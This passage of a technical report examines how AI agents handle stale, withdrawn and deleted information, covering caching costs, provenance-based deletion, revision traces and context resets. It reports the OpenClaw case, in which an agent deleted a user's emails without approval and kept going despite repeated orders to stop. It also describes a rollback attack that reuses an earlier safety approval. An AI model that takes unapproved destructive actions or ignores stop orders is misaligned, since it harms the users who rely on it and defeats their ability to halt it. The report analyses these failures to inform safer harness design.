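The position of the files in the prompt mattered too. On 50 tasks, the ordinary agent needed 45.7 cycles on average. CORVUS needed 35.5 when the files came right after the system message and 29.8 when they came at the end, after the history. This fits the evidence that models are more influenced by values mentioned close to the question.

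### The cost of refreshing

Prefix caching reuses only the text before the first change, so when Concord corrects something near the start of a long history, the model has to reprocess everything after it. Harnesses that mask old observations have this problem constantly, because each new step pushes another observation past the age limit. In a run traced by *ReFold*, masking lowered the share of input read from the cache from 84% to 23%.

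*Callo* (2026) concludes that append-only histories reflect "what prefix caching makes affordable, not what agents need". It cites earlier work in which removing redundant content cut input tokens by 40% to 60% without reducing the share of tasks solved. Harness developers have been reluctant to remove such content because the model must then reprocess the cached text that follows it.

CORVUS doesn't change the earlier history, so the provider can still reuse that part. But each new step goes between the history and the files, which moves the files later in the context. The provider then has to process all the files again at every call, even when none has changed.

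Take a file of 2,000 tokens that stays in the context for 30 calls, with cached tokens at 10% of the normal price. If the agent reads it once in the ordinary way, the cost is equivalent to

2,000 + 29 × 200 = 7,800 tokens

at the normal price. CORVUS pays for 30 × 2,000 = 60,000. Even an ordinary agent that reread the file every five calls, and kept all six copies, would pay for only 31,800.

Zheng and colleagues report dollar savings of up to 50% per task, but they do not take this into account. Their figures for the Claude models match a flat price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with no discount for cached text. CORVUS might still be cheaper with caching, because it needs fewer calls, but the saving would probably be much smaller than 50% and could disappear when the files are large.

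If the files were near the start instead, the provider could reuse its earlier processing of both the files and the history as long as no file changed. After any change, it would have to process the whole history again. A harness could also put files that rarely change near the start and frequently edited ones at the end.

*Parsing the Stream* (2026) measured how much caching can change a cost comparison. Its tasks had 60 links and ran either with the full history or with a shorter, curated context that the harness refreshed at intervals. Without caching, the full history cost $2.03 and the curated context $0.74. With caching, the full history was cheaper, at $0.37 compared with $0.66. However, the full history had a success rate of only 74%, while the curated context succeeded every time, though the samples were small.

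In the same experiment, refreshing less often lowered the cost from $0.66 with a refresh every 5 steps to $0.61 with one every 10 and $0.55 with one every 20. The success rate stayed at 100%, so the tasks were too easy to reveal any harm from the longer intervals. Saving 11 cents hardly justifies waiting 20 steps instead of 5 to refresh a configuration file that someone might change at any moment.

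Liu and colleagues measured tokens, not money, when they tested Concord. With GLM 5.2, Concord used only about 5% fewer tokens than the untreated agent. The caching lost to a few replacements early in a long history could easily cost more than that saves. The difference from the diff treatment was much larger, at 41%, and is more likely to remain once lost caching is counted.

Engineers are also working on the recomputation itself. *PatchKV* (2026) calls the replacement of a stale tool result a "middle edit", because the text before and after it stays the same. The provider can't simply reuse its cached computation for the later text, because the model produced it with the old value in context. If the value changed from 100 to 50, traces of 100 could remain in that computation. PatchKV tries to recover a usable cache after such an edit without recomputing it from scratch. Callo instead uses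 the outdated computation for speculative decoding, in which a system quickly drafts the next tokens and the exact model then checks them.

### Text written from the old copy

Concord and CORVUS correct copies of files, but not what the agent wrote while it had the old copy. In the shop example, Concord would change the copied threshold to 50 but leave the agent's earlier "no" in the history.

CORVUS also keeps plans and summaries that contain old values. Suppose the agent wrote "orders under 100 pay for shipping" in a plan, and the threshold in the file later changed to 50. CORVUS keeps the plan in the history and puts the updated file at the end. The current value is then in the best position, but both values are in the context, so the model may still use the old one.

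CORVUS guarantees at most one copy of each file in the synced context, but pieces of older versions can remain elsewhere in the prompt. It changes only the file-reading tool, so if the agent prints a file with a shell command, the output stays in the history as an ordinary observation. The agent's edit requests also stay there, and each contains the passage it replaced.

A visible notice has an advantage over silent replacement because it gives the agent a reason to revise what it has already written. The harness could correct the observation and also add a line such as "the threshold changed from 100 to 50 after your last answer". Liu and colleagues tested alerts and replacement separately, so their results don't show how well the two would work together. The added line would put the old value back into the context, which could cause errors in weaker models.

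To correct the agent's own text automatically, the harness would need to identify which sentences depended on the old observation. Concord records which file an observation came from, but not which later answers used it. Liu and colleagues describe identifying those answers as the harder problem and leave it to future work.

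## Why information cannot simply be taken back once an agent has read it

If an agent loses permission to use information it has read, text it has already written from that information may still repeat it or allow someone to work it out.

Suppose the shop's owner lets the agent read a file of supplier prices, which lists a mug at 4. The agent sets the retail price at 12, writes a note that two thirds of the price is profit, and emails the note to a marketing firm. The owner then withdraws permission to read the file. The agent can no longer read it, but the 4 is still in the agent's context. The marketing firm can also calculate the supplier price, because the remaining third of 12 is 4, even though a search of the note for the number 4 would find nothing.

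### The argument and its premises

The argument that the owner can't take the price back has four premises:

- The permission governs future reads of the file.
- The harness sends the text that the agent has already read to the model again on every call.
- Anything the model writes afterwards may depend on that text.
- The harness feeds the model's output back into the context, and the agent may also save it or send it to someone.

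If all of these hold, closing the file leaves copies of the price in place, along with the consequences of reading it.

In current software, permissions cover only reading, but developers could change that. In the ClawMMU design, the harness also checks whether a source is still valid when stored text returns to the context or supplies a value for an action. Hu and colleagues prefer these checks to deletion because copies can sit in caches, search indexes and saved checkpoints, where the harness can't easily find them. But they don't promise that text the model can read will stay confidential. For example, an agent that fails the check when it tries to pay a supplier could still mention the price in a chat.

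### Removing the text from the next call

The premise about resending is easier to attack. The model is stateless, so if the harness leaves the supplier prices out of the next call, the model no longer has them. This objection is correct for the copied text itself, even with ordinary prefix caching, because the provider recomputes everything that follows the deleted text.

The objection fails if the provider saves time by reusing what it has already computed for the later text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *KVEraser* with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They put two statements, each giving a different "magic number" for the same key, into a long irrelevant text. After the model had processed everything, they deleted the earlier statement and asked for the number. The task resembles removing a threshold of 100 from a context that also contains a threshold of 50.

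Deleting the statement's entries from the cache and closing the gap was unreliable because the cached computation for the later text still contained traces of the statement. Telling the model to ignore the statement was also unreliable.

KVEraser instead replaces the deleted entries with artificial ones that a trained component generates to cancel the statement's effect on later answers. Both KVEraser and full recomputation were almost always right at lengths from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Over that range, the time for full recomputation grew by a factor of 17.6, while KVEraser's grew by 30%. Full recomputation was still more accurate in tests with long documents and with malicious instruction files.

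Li and colleagues acknowledge that the cached states still reflect the deleted text. That may be acceptable for an outdated threshold, where the aim is a correct answer, but it is a poor way to enforce a withdrawn permission, because a different question may still bring out the information. Full recomputation removes the information from the model's computation.

### What the remaining messages reveal

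Even full recomputation leaves the agent's own messages in the context, and they may contain the same information in another form.

Olga Ohrimenko demonstrates this in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (September 2026) with a chat in Google's Gemini app, running Gemini 3.6 Flash. The user wrote "I live in Paris" and asked whether there was a river nearby. When the user later asked about swimming and museums, Gemini answered that swimming in the Seine was generally prohibited and recommended the Louvre and two other museums.

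The user then deleted the statement about Paris, the question about the river, and Gemini's replies to both. Next, the user asked for a job application paragraph that included a preferred city. Gemini wrote that the preferred city was Paris.

Gemini's answers identified the city, though the user's remaining questions, such as "Can I swim here?", did not. One chat isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but it shows that a fact may be easy to infer even after every message that names it is deleted.

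### A deletion rule based on context

Ohrimenko proposes a rule that would also have removed the answers about swimming and museums. When the software deletes a message, it must also delete every model message whose context contained it, then every model message whose context contained any of those, and so on until none are left.

Let context(m) be the set of messages that the model received when it wrote message *m*. The dependency set of *m* contains *m* itself and the dependency set of every message written with *m* in its context:

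Dep(m) = {m} ∪ ⋃ Dep(m′), over all m′ with m ∈ context(m′).

Deleting *m* from a history *H* is correct if the new history contains everything in *H* except Dep(m). The software can keep the messages in Dep(m) on disk, as long as it never puts them into a context again.

Ohrimenko works through an eight-message chat in which the user and the model take turns, starting with the user. In message 1 the user says they live in Paris, and in message 2 the model confirms it. The model's replies in messages 4 and 8 also contain enough information to deduce the city.

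Suppose the software selects only relevant messages for each reply. Reply 4 then has messages 1 and 3 in its context, while reply 6 has only message 5. The software records these connections in a provenance graph, with an arrow from each message to every reply that used it as context:

1 → 2, 1 → 4, 3 → 4, 5 → 6, 1 → 8, 7 → 8.

Following the arrows from message 1 leads to 2, 4 and 8, so deleting message 1 also removes those three replies. Reply 6 can stay because no path leads to it from message 1. The table compares this with a harness that sends the full history every time.

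| Model's reply | Selected context | Removed with message 1? | Full-history context | Removed with message 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1, 3 | Yes | 1 to 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No | 1 to 5 | Yes |
| 8 | 1, 7 | Yes | 1 to 7 | Yes |

With the full history, message 1 is in the context of every later reply, so the rule removes all those replies. Only the user's messages 3, 5 and 7 remain, without any answers.

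For a coding agent, the loss could be much larger. If a run has 50 calls and the third requests the supplier prices, Ohrimenko's rule would remove the output of all 47 later calls. Some of those calls edit files, so the harness would also have to trace the prices into those files. Ohrimenko applies the rule to conversations and leaves tool calls and their results to future work.

### Shorter contexts and weaker rules

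Sending less of the history doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the context for each reply is only the previous exchange and the user's new message. Reply 4 then has messages 1, 2 and 3 in its context, reply 6 has messages 3, 4 and 5, and reply 8 has messages 5, 6 and 7. Message 1 is missing from the contexts of replies 6 and 8, but its influence can pass from reply 4 to reply 6 and on to reply 8. The rule therefore still removes every reply.

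The five-message window from the earlier experiment has the same problem. Ohrimenko lists only replies 2, 4 and 8 as dependent on message 1, but reply 6 belongs on the list too, because its context contains messages 1 to 5.

The rule is deliberately strict. It removes any reply that could have used the deleted message, even if the reply is about something else. The premise that later output "may depend" on what the agent has read is weakest here, because the model could have used the information in every case but in many cases probably didn't.

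Ohrimenko suggests some ways to relax the rule. The software could remove only replies that had the deleted message directly in their context, or it could follow the arrows for a limited number of steps. In the five-message window, the first option would remove replies 2, 4 and 6, even though reply 6 apparently doesn't reveal the city. It would keep reply 8, which does reveal it.

Another option is to estimate how much each message influenced a reply, and keep the reply if the influence was small. This would preserve more of the conversation, but a wrong estimate could leave the secret in it. A user might accept that risk for an old restaurant preference but not for a medical record.

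### Asking the model to forget

Ohrimenko built DeLLM, a system that follows the strict rule, and compared it with an ordinary chatbot that kept the full conversation. The chatbot was instructed to remove information from the conversation when the user asked, but it had little means of doing so because its reply only added another message to the history.

DeLLM starts a new model session for every question. It searches a database of past messages for those closest in meaning to the question and puts at most five of them into the context. It then adds arrows from these messages to the reply in the provenance graph. When the user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the arrows from them, and removes everything it reaches. It doesn't store the deletion request, because the request may repeat the information the user wants deleted.

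The tests used two small OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5-nano. One dataset, Persona Facts, describes 100 fictional people. For each person, the user deletes one fact, and the software also checks three facts that should remain. The other, TOFU, contains facts about invented authors, and the user deletes 40 facts about two of them and keeps 400 about 20 others.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the deleted facts before and after the requests. A version with no memory shows how well the model can do by guessing.

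| Model | System | TOFU | Persona Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | Full conversation, asked to forget | 75 → 70 | 100 → 96 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | DeLLM | 95 → 27.5 | 100 → 2.5 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | No memory | 32.5 | 1 |
| gpt-5-nano | Full conversation, asked to forget | 89 → 95 | 100 → 98.5 |
| gpt-5-nano | DeLLM | 92.5 → 37.5 | 100 → 2.5 |
| gpt-5-nano | No memory | 35 | 1.7 |

Asking the model to forget barely worked. With gpt-5-nano on TOFU, accuracy on the facts it was asked to forget rose from 89% to 95%, though that is only about two facts out of 40 and could be chance. Ohrimenko attributes the rise to the deletion requests, each of which repeated the fact and brought it closer to the later question. This fits the evidence that models tend to use values mentioned near the question.

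After deletion, DeLLM's accuracy was close to that of a model with no memory. Its accuracy on TOFU was still 27.5% and 37.5%, but the models without memory also guessed about a third of the answers correctly.

Larger models can fail in the same way. In August 2026, Ohrimenko told a fact to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, and then asked it to forget that fact. The fact reappeared in the next exchange. In Microsoft's Copilot, a fact that was removed from the list of saved memories stayed in the chat history, and Copilot referred to it later. These are single examples, so they don't show how often larger models fail.

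*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested requests to forget on a larger scale. Its benchmark, BEMULA, contains 50 long conversations with 135 such requests. Some concern facts the user never stated but that follow from others, like the price of the mug. Each conversation also has a control version with small talk in place of the requests, so a system gets credit for forgetting information only if it had stored it.

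After a user asks for information to be deleted, the benchmark tests whether the system still reveals it, including in role play and yes-or-no guessing games. It also tests whether unrelated memories survive and whether the system can learn a similar new fact. Across six memory systems and three language models, no combination handled more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%) correctly from end to end, and most handled none. They either left the information open to simple tricks or deleted far more than the user had asked.

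A system can get most of a request right and still fail an end-to-end measure of success. Ohrimenko's tests used direct questions, so DeLLM's good results don't show how it would do against tricks like those in BEMULA.

### The price of deleting more or less

DeLLM's deletions did not harm its answers about the facts that users wanted to keep. On Persona Facts, it answered practically all questions about those facts correctly before and after deletion. On TOFU, its accuracy on such questions rose after deletion from 83.5% to 89.3% with gpt-4.1-nano and from 76.3% to 85.3% with gpt-5-nano, perhaps because fewer irrelevant facts could take the place of relevant ones in the context.

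The selective contexts did reduce accuracy in ordinary use. In a third dataset, of long conversations between people, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with gpt-4.1-nano, compared with 84% for the same model with the whole conversation. With gpt-5-nano, it answered 69%, compared with 76%. Sometimes the search missed the message that contained the answer. A limit of five messages would probably reduce a coding agent's performance more, since it often needs a record of the steps it has just taken.

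A simpler method is to keep the full history, score how similar each message is to the user's request, and delete every message that scores above a threshold. Ohrimenko tried this with gpt-4.1-nano on 20 of the fictional people.

With a threshold of 0.8, the model could still answer about 80% of the questions about deleted facts. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 reduced this to 9%, but accuracy on the facts to be kept fell from 100% to 86%. The software needed a threshold of 0.1 to delete as thoroughly as DeLLM, and the model then answered only 25.8% of the questions about the facts to be kept.

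The best threshold also depends on the data. With a threshold of 0.4, the model could still answer 18% of the questions about deleted facts in the conversations between people, compared with about 50% for the fictional people. An operator who tuned the threshold on one kind of conversation could therefore fail to remove a lot of information from another.

DeLLM still relies on such a search to find the message that the user wants to delete, unless the user identifies it exactly. It also doesn't record connections between the user's own messages. If the user wrote "I live in Paris" and later "I usually run next to the Seine", the graph has no arrow between the two. Ohrimenko suggests showing the user everything the software is about to delete and why.

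### When the finished work reveals what the agent left out

People often withdraw information less formally, by telling the agent to leave it out of a document. The information stays in the agent's context, and the agent has to avoid passing it on.

Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026) found in *Nothing to See Here* that models often comply with a request to leave something out, then reveal it while describing what they changed. In one test, the user wanted a Saturday schedule for Sam, who was planning a car route. The user added a family member's fertility appointment, then wrote, "Actually, don't mention that one." GLM-5.2 kept the appointment out of the schedule, but it began its message to Sam by promising to "leave the Maya IVF retrieval out".

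The researchers call such statements revision traces. They created 100 tasks and ran them on six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models worked either in a plain conversation or as agents that read the material from files. The researchers treated the whole final reply as the text the recipient would get.

After the user withdrew an item, 56.9% of conversation replies and 50.3% of agent replies contained a trace of the revision. Many traces showed only that something had changed. A separate model that saw only the final reply could identify the withdrawn item in 13.7% of conversation cases and 13.4% of agent cases. It could identify withdrawn personal information in 18.7% of cases, but it never recovered a withdrawn password or other credential.

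The traces caused nearly all of this disclosure. The reading model identified the item in 303 of 1,239 replies. When the researchers deleted the sentence containing the trace, the number fell to 24. Deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length lowered it only to 293.

Models also leave traces when the user rules something out from the beginning. In 794 matched cases, 35.6% of replies had a trace when the first message excluded the item, and 48.7% did when only the last message excluded it. The share rose to 64.6% when the user had asked for the item and then withdrawn it, so the change of mind increased traces beyond the effect of a late instruction.

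These tasks gave the models many opportunities to leave a trace. In three collections of public conversations, Zhang and colleagues found traces after 8.8% of 26,753 revision requests, but most of those requests didn't withdraw anything. In WildChat, the largest collection, 36.8% of the withdrawals led to a trace.

Most traces appeared before or after the requested document, where a person could cut them before forwarding it. When an agent sends its own messages, there may be no one to remove them. Telling the model to return only the document, with no notes or explanation, reduced the share of replies with traces from 59.7% to 27.5%, and successful identifications from 15.3% to 4.7%.

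A filter that deletes sentences containing traces of the withdrawn item did better, reducing identifications from 13.7% to 1.3% in conversations and from 13.4% to 3.1% for agents. But the filter used a list of names for the item, so someone has to keep a record of the information to block it.

### Information in the context and in the weights

A model can also appear to forget an answer that is still inside it. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to answer "forgot" when a question concerned a marked word. If the prompt marked "Paris", the model was supposed to answer "forgot" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. In one test, the smaller Llama 2 model did this for 85% of the questions about marked words and answered 80% of the other questions correctly.

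The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. For the Eiffel Tower question, the middle layers gave "Paris", and "forgot" appeared only in the last layer. The effect varied across datasets and almost disappeared when the researchers trained only the last layer.

These are old models, and they had learned the facts in training, not from a file in the context. The result still shows why a reply of "forgot" is weak evidence that the information is gone. Guo and colleagues similarly found that a model's internal state can contain one value while its answer gives another.

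Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove facts that a model learned in training. Training stores information in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and no single number holds the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The surest method is to retrain the model without the unwanted data, which is expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, but Ohrimenko cites evidence that people can sometimes still extract the data afterwards.

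*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on one fact after another until it could no longer answer any test question about some of the earlier ones. Forgotten facts that had been taught by repeated statements still kept about 69% of the increase in log-probability from their original training, so much of the training's effect remained in the weights.

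Text in an agent's context is much easier to remove than data in a model's weights, which machine unlearning has to untangle. The text has an exact position, and leaving it out doesn't change the model. Deletion is still hard because the agent uses the text to write new text, which spreads the information. Deleting an agent's memories therefore means tracing data through messages and files.

Unlearning would not solve the shop owner's problem either, because the supplier's price was never in the weights. Even if it had been, a model that had unlearned the price could get it again from any note left in the context. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) cites earlier research in which information in the context restored knowledge that unlearning was supposed to have removed.

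However, if the provider later trained a model on the agent's conversations, the price could also enter the weights. The owner would then need both kinds of deletion.

### What deletion cannot reach

The harness can delete the supplier's price and its own copy of the note, but it can't delete the email the marketing firm has received. Anyone who has read the email knows the price, and if the firm's own agent has opened it, the price is in that agent's context too.

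A system can stop an action only until the action takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* tested this with GPT, Fable and Sonnet coding agents that fixed bugs and prepared to publish their work. In 12 cases, the owner revoked the approval before publication. All 12 changes went into production when the publishing service checked only the release itself, but the service blocked all 12 when it also checked the approval at the moment of publication.

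A check at that moment is therefore very useful, but it can't help once the agent has made the change or sent the message. The paper's guarantee explicitly excludes information an agent has already disclosed. Hu and colleagues also list actions taken before a revocation as an open problem.

The owner can sometimes repair the damage. The agent could change the mug's price or ask the firm to delete the email. These are new actions, though, and whether they work depends on other people. They don't restore the situation before the agent read the file.

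Revocation is impossible in the sense that no change to the permission or the context can guarantee that an earlier read will have no further effect once its results have reached someone else or shaped a decision.

The harness can revoke information from storage it controls, but this can take a lot of work. It can remove the original text, recompute what followed, and delete or rewrite everything that depended on it. How much work this takes depends heavily on whether the harness recorded these dependencies as they arose. Ohrimenko could not apply the full DeLLM method to the conversations between people because nobody had recorded which messages led to which. Information-flow labels, which pass from data to whatever an agent derives from it, are another way to keep such a record.

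Without a record, the safe choice is to discard everything the agent wrote after the read, including saved sessions, summaries and logs that would outlast a context reset. Marking the information as revoked is easier, but it works only if the software enforces the mark. The memory systems that Shen and colleagues tested did not do this by default.

Cleaning up is also easier if the agent had few places to put the information. An agent that works in a temporary copy of a project, with no network access, leaves a limited set of files to check or throw away. If the agent can send email and publish code, the owner may never find every copy.

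The owner of some secrets can make every copy useless without finding it, for example by changing a password the agent has read. A supplier's price is harder to deal with because it stays valuable until the supplier changes it, and a customer's home address or medical history may stay sensitive for life.

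## What a context reset removes and what survives it

A context reset removes some or all of the earlier history from the next model call's context. The model can't use the removed text in that call, but copies may remain in files, saved conversations and on the provider's servers, and some of these copies can be loaded into a later call.

### The operations

The simplest reset is a new session. In Claude Code, `/clear` starts an empty conversation. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* explains that the program saves the old conversation and the user can reopen it with `/resume`. Codex has `/new` and `/clear` for the same purpose. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* distinguishes these from the keyboard shortcut Ctrl+L, which clears only the terminal view. The model still receives the whole chat after the user presses it.

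Anthropic lists CLAUDE.md and "auto memory", a set of notes saved from earlier sessions, among the things Claude Code loads into a new session before the user types anything.

Branching a session keeps everything in its context. Claude Code's `/branch` and Codex's `/fork` both copy the conversation so far, including any file contents in it, into a new one.

**Clearing old tool results** removes what the agent observed but keeps the conversation around it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that developers can turn on in the company's API. By default it starts when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool results and replaces older ones with a placeholder. The agent's messages stay, and so do its tool requests unless the developer chooses to clear them too.

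**A sliding window** keeps only the latest part of the history, whatever it contains. Ark, for example, sends the model only the last four steps.

**Compaction** can shorten a history drastically. In an example from Anthropic, the history of an agent that has analysed 52 files shrinks from nearly 100,000 tokens to a summary of 2,000 or 3,000. Users of Claude Code and Codex can request compaction themselves instead of waiting for it to happen automatically. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, Codex summarises the relevant information and discards "less relevant details".

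A **sub-agent** is a second agent that works on part of the task in its own context. In Claude Code, the main agent gets back only a summary and a little metadata, so the files the sub-agent read never enter the main context.

**Rewinding** returns to an earlier point. Claude Code records a checkpoint at each user prompt, and the user can later restore the conversation, the files or both.

### Following a payment key

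Suppose card payments are failing in the shop, and the agent opens `.env`, a configuration file that contains the key to the shop's payment account. The agent tests the connection with a shell command that includes the key. It then uses its file-editing tool to write a troubleshooting note in the project, and copies the key into the note.

The table shows where the key remains after each operation. Every row except the sliding window follows the documented behaviour of Claude Code and Anthropic's API. In the sub-agent row, the sub-agent does all this work instead of the main agent.

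| Operation | Next model input | Summary | Notes and files | Transcript on disk | Provider's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | No, unless a startup file contains it | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clearing old tool results | Yes, in the shell command | None | Yes | Yes, if the client saves its history | Yes |
| Sliding window | Only if a recent step repeats it | None | Yes | Depends on the harness | Yes |
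| Compaction | Only if the summary, a kept message or a reloaded file contains it | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sub-agent | Only if its report contains it | Possibly, in the report | Yes | Yes, in the sub-agent's transcript | Yes |
| Rewinding the conversation to before the read | No | None | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Rewinding only the files | Yes | None | In `.env`, but no longer in the note | Yes | Yes |

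The entries for the provider's logs assume that the provider keeps logs and that the retention period hasn't ended.

Clearing tool results removes the contents of `.env`, but the agent's copy of the key stays in the shell command because that command is part of a tool request. Anthropic does the clearing on its own servers, while the developer's program keeps the full history and continues to send it, so Anthropic still receives the old result even though the model does not.

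A developer can combine this feature with a memory tool. The model then gets a warning, as the context approaches the limit, to save important information to memory files before the results disappear. This helps with long tasks, but it gives the agent a reason to write the key into another file just before the harness removes it from the context.

The data that survives compaction depends largely on what the model puts in the summary. Anthropic's default prompt for one version instructs the model to include details "that aren't obvious" and information that would prevent repeated work. A working payment key could easily seem to be something the summary should include.

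Claude Code also rereads up to five files immediately after compaction, picking the most recently modified of those the agent has read or edited. If a file exceeds 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its path. Rereading helps with stale copies because the model gets the current contents instead. But if the shop's owner has just changed the key in `.env`, that file is now among the most recently modified, and Claude Code may put the new key into the context without the agent asking for it.

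The agent may also still be able to read the old text. Anthropic notes that when a user summarises part of a conversation from the rewind menu, the original messages stay in the transcript "so Claude can still reference the details". If those messages include a key from `.env`, a permission rule that blocks only that file would not necessarily stop the agent from reading the key in the transcript.

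### Copies on disk and on the provider's servers

Claude Code saves everything that passes through a tool in a transcript on the user's disk. Anthropic warns that if a tool reads a `.env` file, the value is stored there in plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions.

The retention periods differ widely. Anthropic's *Data usage*, as of May 2026, gives the periods for Anthropic's servers, and OpenAI gives the period for its own logs.

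| Copy | Documented retention |
|---|---|
| Claude Code transcript | 30 days by default, at least 1 day if saved |
| Transcript of a session in Claude Desktop or Cowork | Usually no limit unless the user or an administrator sets one |
| Temporary files in Claude Code's scratchpad | As long as the session's transcript, unless the operating system clears them sooner |
| Claude Code's earlier versions of edited files | About 30 days after the session last saved one |
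| Claude Code's auto memory | Until someone deletes it |
| Anthropic's servers, business and API accounts | 30 days as standard, or none under a zero-retention agreement |
| Anthropic's servers, consumer accounts | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows model improvement |
| Transcript sent with Claude Code's `/feedback` command | 5 years |
| OpenAI's API logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days by default, longer if the law requires it |

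The key can also survive in the saved versions of edited files. Claude Code backs up a file before changing it, so if the agent edits the troubleshooting note a second time, the backup contains the key even if the new version doesn't.

The provider's prefix cache may also keep an entry for the old text after a reset, but in Claude Code the entry expires within an hour.

A user can delete some of these copies early with `claude purge`, which removes a project's transcripts, auto memory and saved file versions. The command leaves the scratchpad and any memory dumps made with `/heapdump`. Those dumps contain the full conversation and any credentials the program held. A user can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts, but then can't resume the session.

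Codex has a setting that controls whether it saves transcripts to a file named `history.jsonl`, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. But according to a guide from Inventive HQ, an outside company, Codex saves full transcripts in separate session files and uses `history.jsonl` to record the user's prompts. Anyone trying to remove a secret from Codex should therefore check both `history.jsonl` and the session files.

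### What the agent loses

Resets save tokens and can remove old values, but they also remove information the agent needs. In Anthropic's example of 52 files, the summary gives the main findings, and the agent has to reopen a file for anything else. Clearing tool results also breaks the prefix cache. Anthropic therefore lets developers set a minimum amount to clear each time, so that the tokens saved justify losing the cache.

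Lost decisions are harder to recover because they may not be in any file. Suppose the shop's agent tried a new payment library, found that it charged some customers twice, and went back to the old one. The code now looks as if nobody had tried the new library. If the summary leaves out the failed attempt, the agent may switch to the new library again. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks the model to record failed approaches and the reasons for decisions, but it still considers this kind of compaction less suitable for tasks that require precise recall of early details or an exact record of many variables.

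A summary can also preserve a stale value and make it harder to correct. For example, it may include "Free shipping starts at 100" without the name of the source file or the time it was read. A system such as Concord, which tracks the sources of observations to replace old ones, could not replace this value unless it also recorded the source of each sentence in the summary.

Compaction can also remove instructions. Claude Code reloads the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder after compaction, but rules that apply only to certain paths become part of the history when they load, so the harness summarises them with everything else. Anthropic recommends moving a rule to the main file if it has to survive compaction.

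### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported losing emails after compaction apparently removed an instruction from an agent's context. Yue was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home with access to an email account.

Willison, a programmer and blogger, reproduced Yue's explanation. Yue had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, Yue wrote, "it lost my original instruction". The agent then began deleting emails.

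Screenshots show that Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing and told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it carried on. In Fortune, Goldman (2026) quotes Yue describing having to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails.

The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, so the successful trials gave little evidence about what would happen after it.

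Yue's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue says she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions that were easy to find in the agent's files, and adds, "Maybe I missed something". An instruction she missed could have contributed. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after three new orders to stop. The harness may not have passed those orders to the model in time, since a message has no effect until it is part of a model call.

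Afterwards, according to TechBriefly, the agent saved a rule to its memory that it must not perform bulk email operations without explicit approval. This rule should survive compaction better than an instruction in the chat, if the harness reloads it. But it still works only if the model follows it. A harness that blocked the delete command until Yue approved it would have protected the inbox even if the model had received no instruction.

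### Rewinding the files or the conversation

Rewinding the files and rewinding the conversation are separate operations. Anthropic gives developers who build on Claude Code a function that restores files to an earlier checkpoint, and specifies that "the conversation history and context remain intact". In the interactive version, users can choose which to rewind.

Suppose the agent has read the shop's configuration file, which sets the free-shipping threshold at 100. The user asks the agent to lower the threshold to 50, and the agent edits the file. Later the user wants to undo the change.

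| What the user restores | Threshold in the file | Latest threshold in the context | Likely answer for an order of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 100 | 50 | "Ships free", which is wrong |
| Conversation only | 50 | 100 | "Does not ship free", which is wrong |
| Both | 100 | 100 | "Does not ship free", which is right |

If the user restores only the files, the agent's context still describes an edit that is no longer in the file. If the user restores only the conversation, the edit is still in the file, but the context has no record of it. In both cases the agent would get the right answer by reading the file again, but nothing in the context gives it a reason to.

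Restoring both the files and the context usually keeps them consistent, but Claude Code doesn't restore every file change. It tracks changes made with its own editing tools, not those made with shell commands. If the agent had used a shell command to change the threshold from 100 to 50, rewinding would return the context to 100 but leave 50 in the file. Claude Code also doesn't restore most edits by sub-agents, and it normally doesn't restore changes the user made in another program.

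The mismatch can affect security decisions as well as values. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an attack in which a rollback restores an unsafe version of a project while the agent's earlier approval of a safe version still applies.

### Restoring an old conversation

When a user restores a conversation from an earlier checkpoint, the agent's context contains the observations recorded up to that point, even if their sources have since changed. It has no record of anything the agent did after the checkpoint.

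In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how restoring an agent to an earlier state affects actions that can't be undone. In their main example, an agent transfers $500 to Bob and labels the payment with a random reference number, which the bank uses to recognise duplicates. A fault then crashes the agent, and the harness restores it to a point before the transfer. The restored context shows the payment as still to be made, so the agent pays again, but with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

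The researchers tested this with Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one, which is unsurprising because without a restore it had no reason to pay again. The experiment shows that the bank's protection against duplicates fails if the model generates a new number for each attempt. A harness could avoid this problem by generating the number itself, for example from the order number, and keeping it outside the context.

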